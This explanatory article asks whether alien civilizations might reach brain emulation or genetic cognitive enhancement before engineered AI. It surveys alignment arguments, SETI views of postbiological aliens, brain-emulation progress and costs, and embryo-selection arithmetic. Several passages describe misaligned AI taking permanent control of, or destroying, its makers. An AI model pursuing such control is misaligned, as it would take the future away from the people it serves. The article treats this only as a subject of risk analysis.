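# Alien civilizations that reach brain emulation or cognitive enhancement before artificial intelligence

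## Which comes first, and why it would matter

A civilization that masters both computing and biology has several ways to create minds more capable than those it evolved with. It can build new minds from scratch, scan a member's brain and run a copy on a computer, or raise the intelligence of later generations by biological means. On Earth, engineered AI is far ahead, and nobody has yet run a copy of a human brain. No known law requires the same order everywhere. Astronomers have found no other civilization, so any belief about the order elsewhere rests on the human case and on the nature of the technologies.

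The order could matter a great deal because an AI gets its goals from the process that produced it, and that process can miss what its makers wanted. If the AI is capable enough, it could permanently take control of its makers' future. A copied or enhanced person starts out with a person's goals, so they may not pose the same risk. If the universe holds many civilizations and many of them lose control to AI they built, some of the others might escape this because they copied or improved their own minds first.

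There seems to be no published estimate of how many alien civilizations would reach brain emulation or cognitive enhancement before artificial intelligence. There is one rough guess about how often civilizations lose control, and a fair amount of writing about what alien minds are made of. Both bear on the question, but only indirectly.

### The routes to a more capable mind

Alignment means making an AI pursue what its makers would want it to pursue. An AI that pursues something else is misaligned. An AI that carries out a careless instruction to the letter can still be misaligned, because what its makers asked for can differ from what they would want. A misaligned AI need not be malicious. In a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips destroys humanity in the process. The philosopher Susan Schneider retells it in UConn Today's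 *Philosopher Ponders ‘Alien Minds’ for NASA* (2015).

De novo AI is artificial intelligence that engineers build or train from scratch, without copying any brain. The leading AI systems on Earth are all of this kind. Neuromorphic AI borrows principles from brains but does not copy any individual's mind. Whole brain emulation uses a detailed scan of a particular brain to run a working copy of it on a computer.

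*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2018) compares these three routes and reports Bostrom's argument that an AI partly copied from the brain would be less safe than either a full emulation or an AI built from the ground up. Bostrom reasons that borrowing from brains produces a messier system than building from the ground up, which makes it harder to align with any chosen set of values. The partial copy may also lack the brain's own safeguards, such as compassion, which an emulation would have.

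Cognitive enhancement raises the intelligence of biological minds by breeding, embryo selection, gene editing or other biological means. At least at first, enhanced people are still the same kind of creature, with parents, childhoods and presumably the usual loyalties.

The order of arrival matters for alignment mainly if value inheritance holds, meaning that an emulated or enhanced mind keeps the values of the people it came from. It may not hold, since someone can edit a copy, and a much more intelligent mind may come to care about different things. Even if it does, the civilization may still build de novo AI later. Eth expects this to happen after emulation, so reaching emulation first might only postpone the danger.

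### A guess that a third of civilizations fail

The closest thing to a numerical estimate comes from the alignment researcher Nate Soares, who in 2022 made what he called a wild guess that one third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He gave little argument for it, described it and his accompanying figures as off the cuff, and warned that some of them might be inconsistent.

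Soares thinks alignment is hard, but not so hard that most species must fail at it. He also guesses that a fair number of species are smarter than humans, more coherent in their thinking, or better coordinated when they reach humanity's present level of technology. A hive-mind species, for instance, would have no need to rush. A species may need only one such advantage. Soares is pessimistic about humanity's own chances, and would have been inclined to put the alien failure rate below a third if not for the conduct of humans, the only technological species anyone has observed.

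A second guess by Soares provides a rough check on the first. If humanity could never build superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human), Soares gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overrun it, a 30% chance that misaligned AI built by aliens would do so, and a 20% chance that humans would keep control of their region of the universe. Misaligned AIs therefore account for three in eight of the cases in which humanity is overrun, which is close to the original third. The two guesses are roughly consistent, but that isn't evidence that they are right. The second guess includes misaligned AIs as a threat to humanity because an AI that destroys its makers still exists afterwards and may expand.

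For that reason, the order also matters to a civilization's neighbours. Soares expects a randomly chosen evolved species to produce a better future, by human standards, than a misaligned AI would. Evolution shaped both humans and aliens, so their values may overlap, whereas AIs are trained through a very different process. Soares holds this view tentatively and allows that plenty of aliens would kill humans if they could, so a civilization that escapes its own AI may still have dreadful values.

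What the one-third guess cannot do is separate the orderings. Some of the surviving two thirds may have aligned their de novo AI, and others may have had emulated or enhanced minds in charge before the problem arose. A little arithmetic shows how much is left open. Let *s* be the share of civilizations in which emulated or enhanced minds come first, let *r* be the fraction of those that lose control to AI anyway, and let *q* be the fraction of the remaining civilizations that do. Soares's guess then requires

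(1 − *s*) × *q* + *s* × *r* = 1/3.

Many combinations fit, and all of the inputs here are invented. If *s* is 10% and *r* is zero, *q* is about 37%, and the favourable order rescues fewer than 4% of all civilizations. If *s* is 50% and *r* is still zero, *q* rises to two thirds, and the order rescues a third of all civilizations. If *s* is 50% but *r* is half of *q*, because the danger was partly postponed, the order rescues one in nine.

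The arithmetic also assumes that the rescued civilizations would otherwise have run the same risk as the rest, which is doubtful. A patient and well-coordinated species might be more likely to let brain science catch up with computing, but it might also have aligned its AI anyway. In that case, the arithmetic would overstate how much the order itself reduces the risk.

### What "postbiological" covers

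People who write about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have mostly asked what advanced aliens are made of, and a common answer is that they are no longer biological. This is not quite the same as saying that AI took over, which would be strong testimony that nearly every civilization is AI-first.

The fullest early statement of the idea is *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), in which the historian of science Steven Dick defines a postbiological universe as one where most intelligent life "has evolved beyond flesh and blood intelligence". His argument has three premises. First, intelligence could have arisen in the Milky Way four or five billion years ago, so other civilizations may be extremely old. Second, a technological civilization lasts more than a hundred years, and probably much longer. Third, cultural change is faster than biological evolution over such spans.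 Dick attributes this change to what he calls the Intelligence Principle, which holds that a culture will improve intelligence to the extent that it can, because a society that declines to do so loses out to competitors.

Dick uses these premises to sort a civilization's history into stages, counted in years since it entered the age of electronic computers. It is biological for the first hundred years, may consist of machine-biology hybrids and genetically engineered people between 100 and 1,000 years, and is almost certainly postbiological after that. Dick then divides roughly a thousand years of biology by a billion years of existence and concludes that only one civilization in a million is biological. Both durations are assumptions. With a lifetime of 10,000 years, which Dick reports that even some pessimists thought not unlikely, the same division gives one in ten.

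The Intelligence Principle doesn't specify which route comes first. Dick applies it to "biotechnology, genetic engineering, or AI". The forecasts he draws on include the roboticist Hans Moravec's, in which artificial descendants usurp the human race, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, in which willing people scan their brains and live on as software. Both outcomes count as postbiological, though they are very different for anyone worried about alignment. Dick leans towards machines because, he argues, the structure of the brain limits what genetic engineering can achieve, and biotechnology is a step towards AI.

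The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio reach a similar conclusion from physics. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, they argue that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains, that computers have no such limits, and that organic intelligence may therefore be a brief phase before machines take over. They think inorganic intelligence might overtake humans within one or two centuries. Seth Shostak, a SETI astronomer, said at a symposium described in *Preparing for alien life* (2014) that getting from radio to thinking machines takes "a few centuries at most". More recently, *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) considers it reasonable to assume that any existing extraterrestrial intelligence went through its AI transition long ago.

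Some researchers leave open whether AI would take over. Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, lists three possibilities without ranking them: AI stays the helper of a biological species that keeps control, the two develop in parallel and the interests of both continue to count, or AI takes over and biology becomes insignificant. Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury write in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* that postbiological evolution need not abandon the biological substrate, and that it makes no key difference to their analysis whether advanced civilizations are best described as "being computers" or "having computers". That is reasonable for their purpose, which is to work out where in the galaxy computation runs most efficiently, but it is the most important distinction for determining who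 is in charge.

A more basic objection is that a civilization may never develop any of these technologies. The blog Conscious Entities, discussing Schneider's work, points out that two of the longest-lived human cultures, the Egyptian and the Chinese, were very stable and showed few signs of heading towards anything posthuman. The last five centuries of steady innovation could be an anomaly. If so, the question of which comes first doesn't apply to many civilizations, and they are safe from their own AI because they never build any.

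### Schneider's biologically inspired superintelligences

Schneider comes closest to the question of ordering, because she asks what alien superintelligences descend from. In *Alien minds*, Schneider (2015) states flatly that the most sophisticated civilizations will be postbiological, "forms of artificial intelligence". Her website still describes the most intelligent alien life as probably superintelligent AI. In an interview with UConn Today, she limited the claim to the most advanced civilizations and thought it likely that older species had already passed human intelligence "through altering their biological natures", which sounds more like enhancement than AI.

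Schneider's Nautilus essay "It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien" (2020) uses "postbiological" rather than "artificial" because the line between biological and synthetic is not sharp. She writes that a mind that reached superintelligence through purely biological enhancement would be postbiological, though many people would not call it an AI. So a civilization could take the enhancement route from beginning to end and still fit the forecast that advanced aliens are postbiological.

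Within this broad class, Schneider's *Alien Minds*, as printed in the anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, singles out "biologically-inspired superintelligences", or BISAs, as especially important for thinking about aliens. The Nautilus essay, which doesn't use the acronym, suggests that some of the first superintelligent AIs could have cognitive systems roughly modelled on biological brains. Humans might then understand their structure in outline, and the AIs might even retain goals that biological beings have, "such as reproduction and survival". According to the blog Conscious Entities, Schneider expects BISAs to predominate because reverse engineering a brain is probably the quick way to a conscious machine. One of her tentative inferences, the blog reports, is that the brain structure of the species that built a BISA would give insight into how the BISA thinks. Rees and Livio,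 by contrast, conclude that humans will be unable to understand the motives of any intelligence that SETI finds.

Schneider's text does not show that BISAs would carry their makers' values forward in machine form. Her example of "roughly modeled" is deep learning, the technique behind today's de novo AI, and on that reading a BISA may have little in common with a brain. The goals she mentions, survival and reproduction, are ones that organisms in general pursue. A machine that pursued them with no regard for its makers would be misaligned, and probably more dangerous for having them. Schneider adds that a self-improving AI could quickly change into something unrecognizable, unless it chose to limit its own design by keeping the cognitive features of the species it was modelled on. The category is therefore useful for identifying which alien minds humans might partly understand, but it is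 a poor guide to whether those minds share their makers' values.

### What "first" has to mean

A civilization's ordering is the sequence in which its emulated minds, enhanced minds and AIs built from scratch become able to shape its future. The civilization is emulation-first, enhancement-first or AI-first depending on which kind of mind does so first. Neuromorphic AI counts as AI because it does not copy any individual's mind and so does not carry over anyone's values.

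If a civilization ran one emulated brain for an afternoon, at ruinous cost and a hundredth of normal speed, it would show that emulation is possible, but the same people as before would make every later decision. To shape the future, the new minds need enough numbers, speed or authority to steer the choices that are hard to undo, above all the choice of what further minds to build. They could do this without ruling, perhaps by doing a decisive share of the research.

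The first kind of mind must also lead by long enough to matter. Calendar years are a poor measure of this, because an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would do a thousand years of thinking in one year, while a child selected as an embryo has to grow up before contributing anything. A better test is whether the leading minds had a real chance to change how the next kind arrived, by delaying it, forbidding it or working out how to align it. If no kind of mind had that chance, none meaningfully came first, and the civilization should get no label.

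Four cases put some strain on this definition.

An AI trained on its makers' writings learns a great deal about what they value, including arguments about values that most of them have never read. It is still de novo AI, because its makers trained it from scratch and copied no brain. It can learn to write as they do without acquiring the motives behind their writing. Perhaps it would acquire those motives to some degree, which would be very good news, but that would mean the makers had succeeded at aligning an AI by training it on text. A civilization where such systems take the lead is AI-first, even if the systems can discuss its ethics fluently.

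A generic emulation is harder to classify. Suppose engineers work out how the brains of their species develop and function, and then run a typical one that matches no individual and has no memories. Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain, so under the strict definitions this is neuromorphic AI. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead groups minds by whether their functional architecture closely resembles that of the human brain, whatever they are made of, and a faithful generic emulation would presumably qualify. The classification matters because Bostrom objected that neuromorphic AI lacks safeguards like compassion. That objection may not apply to a generic emulation that reproduces the mechanisms of compassion, though it would still need an upbringing. It would apply to one that reproduces only the mechanisms of learning. The strict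 label is the cautious choice, because it doesn't assume that a mind has inherited values when it wasn't copied from any particular individual.

Dick places hybrids of brain and machine between 100 and 1,000 years into the computer age. Cognitive enhancement covers biological means only, so a brain full of implants does not automatically count. The classification depends on which part directs the thinking. Schneider discusses chips that take over the work of a damaged brain region, and a person who replaced region after region with such chips would end up with something close to an emulation of their own brain. If the implant instead connects the brain to a system that engineers trained elsewhere, and the person mostly approves what that system proposes, the civilization is AI-first with biological partners. Many hybrids would fall in between. If Dick's timetable is roughly right, a civilization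 could spend centuries in that middle range, with no clear fact about which kind of mind was leading.

In the last case, a generation of enhanced scientists builds de novo AI before they retire. Enhanced minds arrived earlier and did the decisive work, but the classification depends on whether they changed how AI arrived. If they only made it arrive sooner, the civilization is AI-first. If they used their extra ability to delay the project until they understood alignment, or to solve alignment outright, their thirty-year lead was long enough to make the civilization enhancement-first. One of Soares's reasons for optimism is similar, since a species that happens to be smarter than humans when it reaches computing has the advantage of those scientists without having enhanced anyone. Such a species is AI-first by the definition, but it may be as safe as many that are not.

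## What it takes to emulate a brain

A civilization can be emulation-first only if it learns to copy brains accurately and to run the copies cheaply enough that they influence its decisions. The only evidence about how hard this is comes from neuroscience on Earth. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a roadmap in 2008, when the idea was still largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed progress since then. Researchers had become far better at recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and running large models, but they had not faithfully emulated any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons.

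Zanichelli and colleagues keep the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Only an emulation is a candidate for value inheritance. A language model trained on someone's diary, for example, would be a simulation. Asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent something plausible, while an emulation could draw on the actual memory or report that it had none.

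### Wiring and rules

Emulating a particular brain requires knowing its wiring and the rules by which neurons compute and change. The wiring is which neurons connect to which, through what synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals), and how strongly.

Wiring differs from person to person and holds much of what a lifetime of experience has left behind, so engineers would have to read it afresh from every brain they copied. The rules governing how the brain's parts behave are probably much the same across a species, apart from some genetic variation, so engineers would have to do most of the work of learning them only once. An emulation needs the rules to run and the wiring map to reproduce a particular individual.

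### From tissue to a running model

Mapping a brain's wiring destroys the brain. Technicians first treat the tissue with chemicals that hold its structure in place. For electron microscopy, they then cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. For expansion microscopy, they soak it in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in diapers, which swells and enlarges the tissue up to about twenty times. Ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometres, but they can resolve synapses in expanded tissue.

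Expansion also lets researchers label particular proteins, such as the receptors at a synapse, with fluorescent markers, whereas electron microscope images show shape but little chemistry. Two synapses that look alike can behave differently because their receptors differ. Scanning destroys the brain, so if a scan leaves out a molecule that turns out to matter, researchers can't go back and record it.

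A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and an estimated 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, with 170 trillion a common working figure. Zanichelli and colleagues report that imaging all of it within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds, or 300,000 microscope-years. Expansion microscopy isn't faster yet. One recent method imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres would take around 900,000 microscope-years. Another light microscope captures images 56 times as fast, but not sharply enough to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine its speed with the first method's resolution, the total would fall to roughly 16,000 microscope-years.

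Images at this resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The best compression methods shrink such images by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes, or 20 million terabytes. If it takes 100 bits to describe a synapse, the useful content, the wiring of a whole human brain, fits in about two petabytes, a millionth the size of the raw images.

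Mapping the wiring from the images means following every neuron's branches from one image to the next. Software does most of this, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, and people have to find and correct the errors. In the largest human sample so far, about one cubic millimetre of cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, and the original release contained only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. At that pace, correcting the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 150 million person-years. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that a recent AI tool cuts human proofreading about eightyfold, which would still leave nearly two million person-years of work.

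The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. To simulate the brain, researchers represent each neuron with equations. In the simplest common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, incoming signals add up and slowly leak away, and the neuron fires when the total crosses a threshold. More detailed versions divide the neuron into compartments and track the electric current through each type of ion channel. As the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but omits the exact strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal takes effect and the electrical properties of the neurons.

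Researchers fill these gaps by adjusting the equations until the model's activity matches recordings from living brains. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling the individual cells apart. In mice the record is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, at about two images a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that physical and ethical limits will always prevent complete recordings of a human brain at this level. Emulating a human brain would therefore require a way to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. No such method exists yet, though researchers might develop one in small animals and apply it to people. Even a model that matches recordings well may be wrong, because quite different settings of the equations can produce the same overall activity.

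The last step is to give the model a simulated or robotic body. The model receives signals from the senses and sends signals to the muscles, and the resulting movements change what the senses pick up next. Without this loop, the model would lack most of the input that normally drives a brain, and researchers would have no behaviour to compare with the original's.

### Why the update rules are the hardest part

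The rules that govern a neuron operate on several timescales. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and physiologists have tested the equations for this for decades. Its synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use, over fractions of a second to several seconds, and change strength in lasting ways over minutes and hours. The brain also grows new synapses and removes old ones over days and weeks. The update rules, which govern how neurons and connections change with experience, make learning and memory possible. They are harder to establish for longer timescales.

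One obstacle is that nobody can watch synapses change across a whole brain. Tracking particular synapses over several hours would require imaging them repeatedly, at very high resolution, in an intact living animal. The methods with enough resolution to map a whole brain work only on dead tissue, so each brain yields a single snapshot. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but only in artificial conditions. Existing learning rules reproduce the changes seen under standard laboratory stimulation, but nobody knows whether they hold for a brain's normal, irregular activity.

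Chemistry is the other obstacle. The slower changes involve chains of enzymes, genes switching on and cells building new proteins. Hormones, sleep, stress and drugs all affect these changes, and the usual learning rules leave all of this out. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might think coherently for a few minutes and then learn and develop differently from the original, possibly with a changed personality.

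The most direct way to learn a neuron's update rules is to grow neurons of a known type, stimulate them in a controlled way, preserve them after a set time and examine their molecules. Each measurement uses up its sample. If each measurement costs $30 to $100, a million would cost somewhere near $100 million, and a hundred million would cost several billion. The total cost depends on how many neuron types behave differently and how much each type's behaviour varies with circumstances. Both are unknown, because nobody has worked out the full update rules for even one type of neuron.

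A computer simulation of the chemistry could show every molecule at every moment, so each run would give more information than a physical experiment. But one recent simulation of a single chain of reactions in one of the tiny protrusions where a neuron receives signals took about 2,400 processor-hours to cover ten seconds. Learning takes minutes to hours and involves many such chains. Better algorithms could greatly reduce the computing time. For now, experiments are cheaper, and most brain models keep their connections fixed.

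### What researchers have built so far

The worm *C. elegans* should be the easiest case, because it has only about 300 neurons and biologists published its wiring in 1986. The most complete model, BAAIWorm (2024), covers 136 of the neurons in fine detail and places them in a simulated body with 96 muscles. Its developers checked five of the modelled neurons against electrical recordings. They then tuned the strengths of the synapses, which they had not measured, until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated worm moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag, and moves forward less well when the developers remove its synapses. This suggests that the wiring contributes to its movement, but the model cannot learn.

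Sceptics often ask why there is still no working emulation of the worm, four decades after its wiring was mapped. Schons answers that researchers lack data on neural activity. A crawling worm twists so much that tracking software loses its neurons, and the best recordings cover about half of them in a worm held still and less than a third in one that moves freely. That is a fair answer, but there is also evidence that the wiring diagram leaves out part of the mechanism. In one experiment, researchers activated individual neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the routes the anatomy predicted, because neurons also influence one another through chemicals released outside synapses. No worm model yet includes neuropeptides, a large family of such chemicals.

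Results for the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who later co-wrote the 2025 report, and colleagues built a running model from the connectome of an adult female fly's brain. The model contained over 127,400 of the brain's roughly 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties, based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and used the chemical each neuron was predicted to release to decide whether it excited or inhibited others. The only free parameter was a global scale for synaptic strength, which they set so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

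Shiu and colleagues then stimulated or silenced neurons in the model's feeding and antenna-grooming circuits and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct. This is strong evidence that, in a fly, wiring alone determines much of what some circuits do. The finding may not carry over to mammals, since fly brains vary little between individuals, and Mineault notes that learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. The test was also narrow. The modelled neurons were silent unless stimulated, and most of the brain stayed silent throughout. The model also had no body and could not learn.

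In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, demonstrated a model of 139,255 fly neurons connected to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but cannot form memories because its connections never change. The article also puts the accuracy of the fly's behaviour at 91%. That figure probably comes from the 2024 test of feeding and grooming circuits, not from a measurement of how well Eon's fly walks.

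Six months later, Google and the HHMI Janelia research campus published a map of a male fly's entire brain and central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls the largest brain map to date. It has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and hobbyists soon used it to play video games. The map includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a modelled brain could in principle move a modelled body through the real motor pathways. Mineault examined the game-playing demonstrations and found that most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. A modelled fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on a single track and failed on others. In some other demonstrations, the connectome contributed very little because separately trained software did the work. As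 of September 2026, Mineault still regarded a complete loop in an intact connectome as an open research problem.

Unlike the fly data, the larval zebrafish data will include both activity and wiring from the same individual. The fish's brain is transparent, and researchers recorded over 70,000 of its roughly 100,000 neurons for two hours while the fish, its head held still, responded to moving patterns, flashes and other scenes. They then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. The recordings, released in 2025 under the name ZAPBench, let modellers test how well they can forecast the brain's activity. One neural network made good short-range forecasts, even for a type of task absent from its training data, but did worse further ahead. It learned from the recordings alone, so it is a simulation. Once the wiring is ready, which Schons expected in 2026, researchers will be able to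 check how much of the activity it explains. The recordings capture only about one image a second, while the fastest neurons change roughly a hundred times faster.

Models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it. The Allen Institute built a model of the visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by simpler ones, and tuned it to match recorded firing rates. Independent experiments confirmed some of its predictions about how the cortex is wired. A later study found that the model's electrical activity disagreed with recordings in other respects, and correcting this required adjusting the connections and adding feedback from elsewhere in the brain. Emulating a whole mouse brain will be an important test. The brain is too large and too opaque for anyone to record all of it, so success would require inferring function from structure, as human emulation also would.

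A group at Fudan University in China ran a human-scale network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. With no human connectome to work from, the group estimated the connections from MRI scans of one author's brain, which are about a million times too coarse to show single cells. It then tuned the model until its activity matched brain scans of a person looking at pictures, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. The run showed that existing computers can handle a network of this size, but it did not copy a brain, because the estimated wiring does not contain anyone's memories.

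### What it would cost to run one

A straightforward program would update every synapse 10,000 times a second. With 170 trillion synapses and about eight arithmetic operations per update, that comes to 14 billion billion operations a second. Nearly all of these operations are wasted, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second and most synapses are idle in between. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives might reduce the work by a factor of 10 to 50.

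Memory then becomes the bottleneck. Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 graphics chips, which would spend most of their time moving data. A rough 2026 estimate is that one emulation at normal speed, with more realistic neurons that can also learn, would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which are high-end AI chips with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each. That looks somewhat optimistic, because at 16 bytes per synapse, the synapses alone would fill about 34,000 of these chips, and the information needed for learning might double this. To stay within the estimate, engineers would have to compress the data or leave out synapses that hardly matter.

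At $2 per chip per hour, the estimate implies a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 for each hour of operation. A senior professional might cost $200 an hour, so the emulation would be 100 to 400 times as expensive as the person it copied. If the same chips could run it at five times normal speed, each hour of thought would cost $4,000 to $16,000, still 20 to 80 times the human rate.

Much higher speeds are difficult on this kind of hardware. The program advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At ten times normal speed, each step must finish within 10 microseconds. In a system of 20,000 chips, solving the neurons' equations takes about that long, which leaves no time for the chips to communicate. An emulation a thousand times faster than a brain would need a different kind of computer.

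One forecast puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. At 20,000 chips per emulation, that would be enough for 5,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else. Even at this early stage, a few thousand emulated people thinking at up to five times normal speed could greatly affect a civilization's future if others gave them authority, but they could hardly take over most of the world's research. Emulation would have to become much cheaper for that. The price would need to halve about eight times from $40,000 an hour to match the professional's hourly rate. A neural network trained to imitate an emulation might be cheaper still, but it would again be a simulation rather than an emulation, and it might drift away from the original over months or years.

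### When emulation might arrive

Schons, who led the 2025 report, expects that researchers could build an accurate, well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval zebrafish's, within three to eight years. If that works, Schons's optimistic guess is that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would push it as far as the late 2090s.

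The costs in this forecast seem to rely on further technical progress. In the same essay, Schons calculates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment. Such progress is plausible, since cost estimates in this field have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million. But nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at that price, and two earlier large projects missed several of their original aims, though they produced useful tools. These were the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, and the billion-euro Human Brain Project, which later took up related goals.

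The forecast also reflects how little effort goes into emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. More money and staff would presumably bring the date forward, though a field this small would need years to train the new staff.

AI could also speed up the work, but Schons doubts that the gains would multiply across dozens of steps that must happen in sequence, many of which depend on the pace of chemistry. Lab-grown neurons, for example, take 1 to 3 months to mature, and even a far more capable AI would have to wait for them, so working out the update rules might take 3 to 12 months. Scanning a mouse brain and testing its emulation could take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more, for a total of 7 to 20 months if nothing goes badly wrong. Very capable AI might therefore shorten the wait for emulation from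 decades to a year or two, but a civilization that used it would have reached AI before emulation.

All of Schons's dates are for emulations without any particular person's memories or character. Schons expects the first emulations to be "generic, rather than personality-preserving", because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains to get enough of it. Strictly, generic emulations count as neuromorphic AI. Copying a particular person would require a complete and sufficiently detailed scan of that person's brain, and update rules accurate enough to keep the copy recognizably the same person as it learns. Schons gives no date for this and considers it even more speculative.

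## How far biological minds can be enhanced

A civilization could enhance cognition by changing an embryo's genes, without a brain scanner or a theory of how neurons compute, because embryonic development already turns genes into a working mind. People differ in intelligence partly because of thousands of small genetic differences, so combining more of the favourable variants in one person should make that person more intelligent. Researchers usually measure intelligence with IQ tests, which are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

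IQ scores can also rise without genetic change. They rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, though the trend may be ending, according to *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Researchers disagree about the causes, which may include better nutrition.

### Selective breeding

Farmers can make sheep heavier by breeding from the heaviest ones in each generation. The expected gain per generation is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the average, multiplied by the heritability, the share of the variation that parents pass on. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen (2016) estimates that genes cause about half of the differences between people in most traits. Suppose parents pass on all of that half, and only the top tenth of a population by IQ has children. Those parents would average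 26 points above the mean, and their children about 13. If the top half had children instead, the gain would be about 6 points.

A human generation takes 25 to 30 years, so ten generations would take at least 250 years. Throughout that time, some authority would have to decide who may have children. The eugenics programmes of the twentieth century tried this with forced sterilization. They did great harm, and none lasted close to ten generations.

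Breeding is the only kind of enhancement that a civilization could complete before it was able to build AI, because it needs no computers. People bred animals for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was, and a civilization could breed its own members using only a record of who performed well. The other methods all depend on computing, since embryo selection and gene editing rely on statistical analysis of hundreds of thousands of genomes, and brain implants are electronic.

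### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilization (IVF) produces several embryos at once. In embryo selection, a clinic removes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. The estimates come from studies that compare people's genomes with their test results or years of schooling. The clinic then implants the embryo with the highest score. Although an embryo can be chosen within weeks, the next generation still takes decades to grow up.

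Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the gain in a 2014 paper, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They treated the predicted scores of a couple's embryos as random draws from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on the parents' average. The expected advantage of the best of *n* embryos over a randomly chosen one is then

gain = *E*(*n*) × *σ*.

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of predicted scores among siblings, and *E*(*n*) is the expected highest value among *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If *Φ*(*x*) is the chance that one draw falls below *x*, the chance that all *n* do is *Φ*(*x*) to the power *n*. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the highest draw, and its average is

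*E*(*n*) = ∫ *x* × *n* × *φ*(*x*) × *Φ*(*x*)^(*n* − 1) d*x*,

where *φ*(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*. The result is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

Shulman and Bostrom assume a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos. The best of ten embryos would then gain about 11.5 points, which is the difference between a clerical and a professional job, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper. The best of 100 would gain about 18.8 points and the best of 1,000 about 24.3. Returns diminish quickly, since the last 900 embryos add only 5.5 points.

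The 7.5 corresponds to a very good predictor. IQ has a variance of 15², or 225. If a predictor captured half of that, its scores would have a variance of 112.5 in the whole population. Only half of the genetic variance lies between siblings, which leaves 56.25, and the square root of that is 7.5. For a predictor that captures a share *v* of the population's variation, the same steps give

*σ* = 15 × √(*v* / 2).

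The gain depends on the square root of *v*, so a predictor that captures a quarter as much variation still delivers half the gain.

### How good the predictors are

In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, Lin and Plomin (2025) combined the two strongest public polygenic scores and tested the combined score on 10,000 white British twins. It predicted almost none of the variation in intelligence in infancy and 12% by early adulthood.

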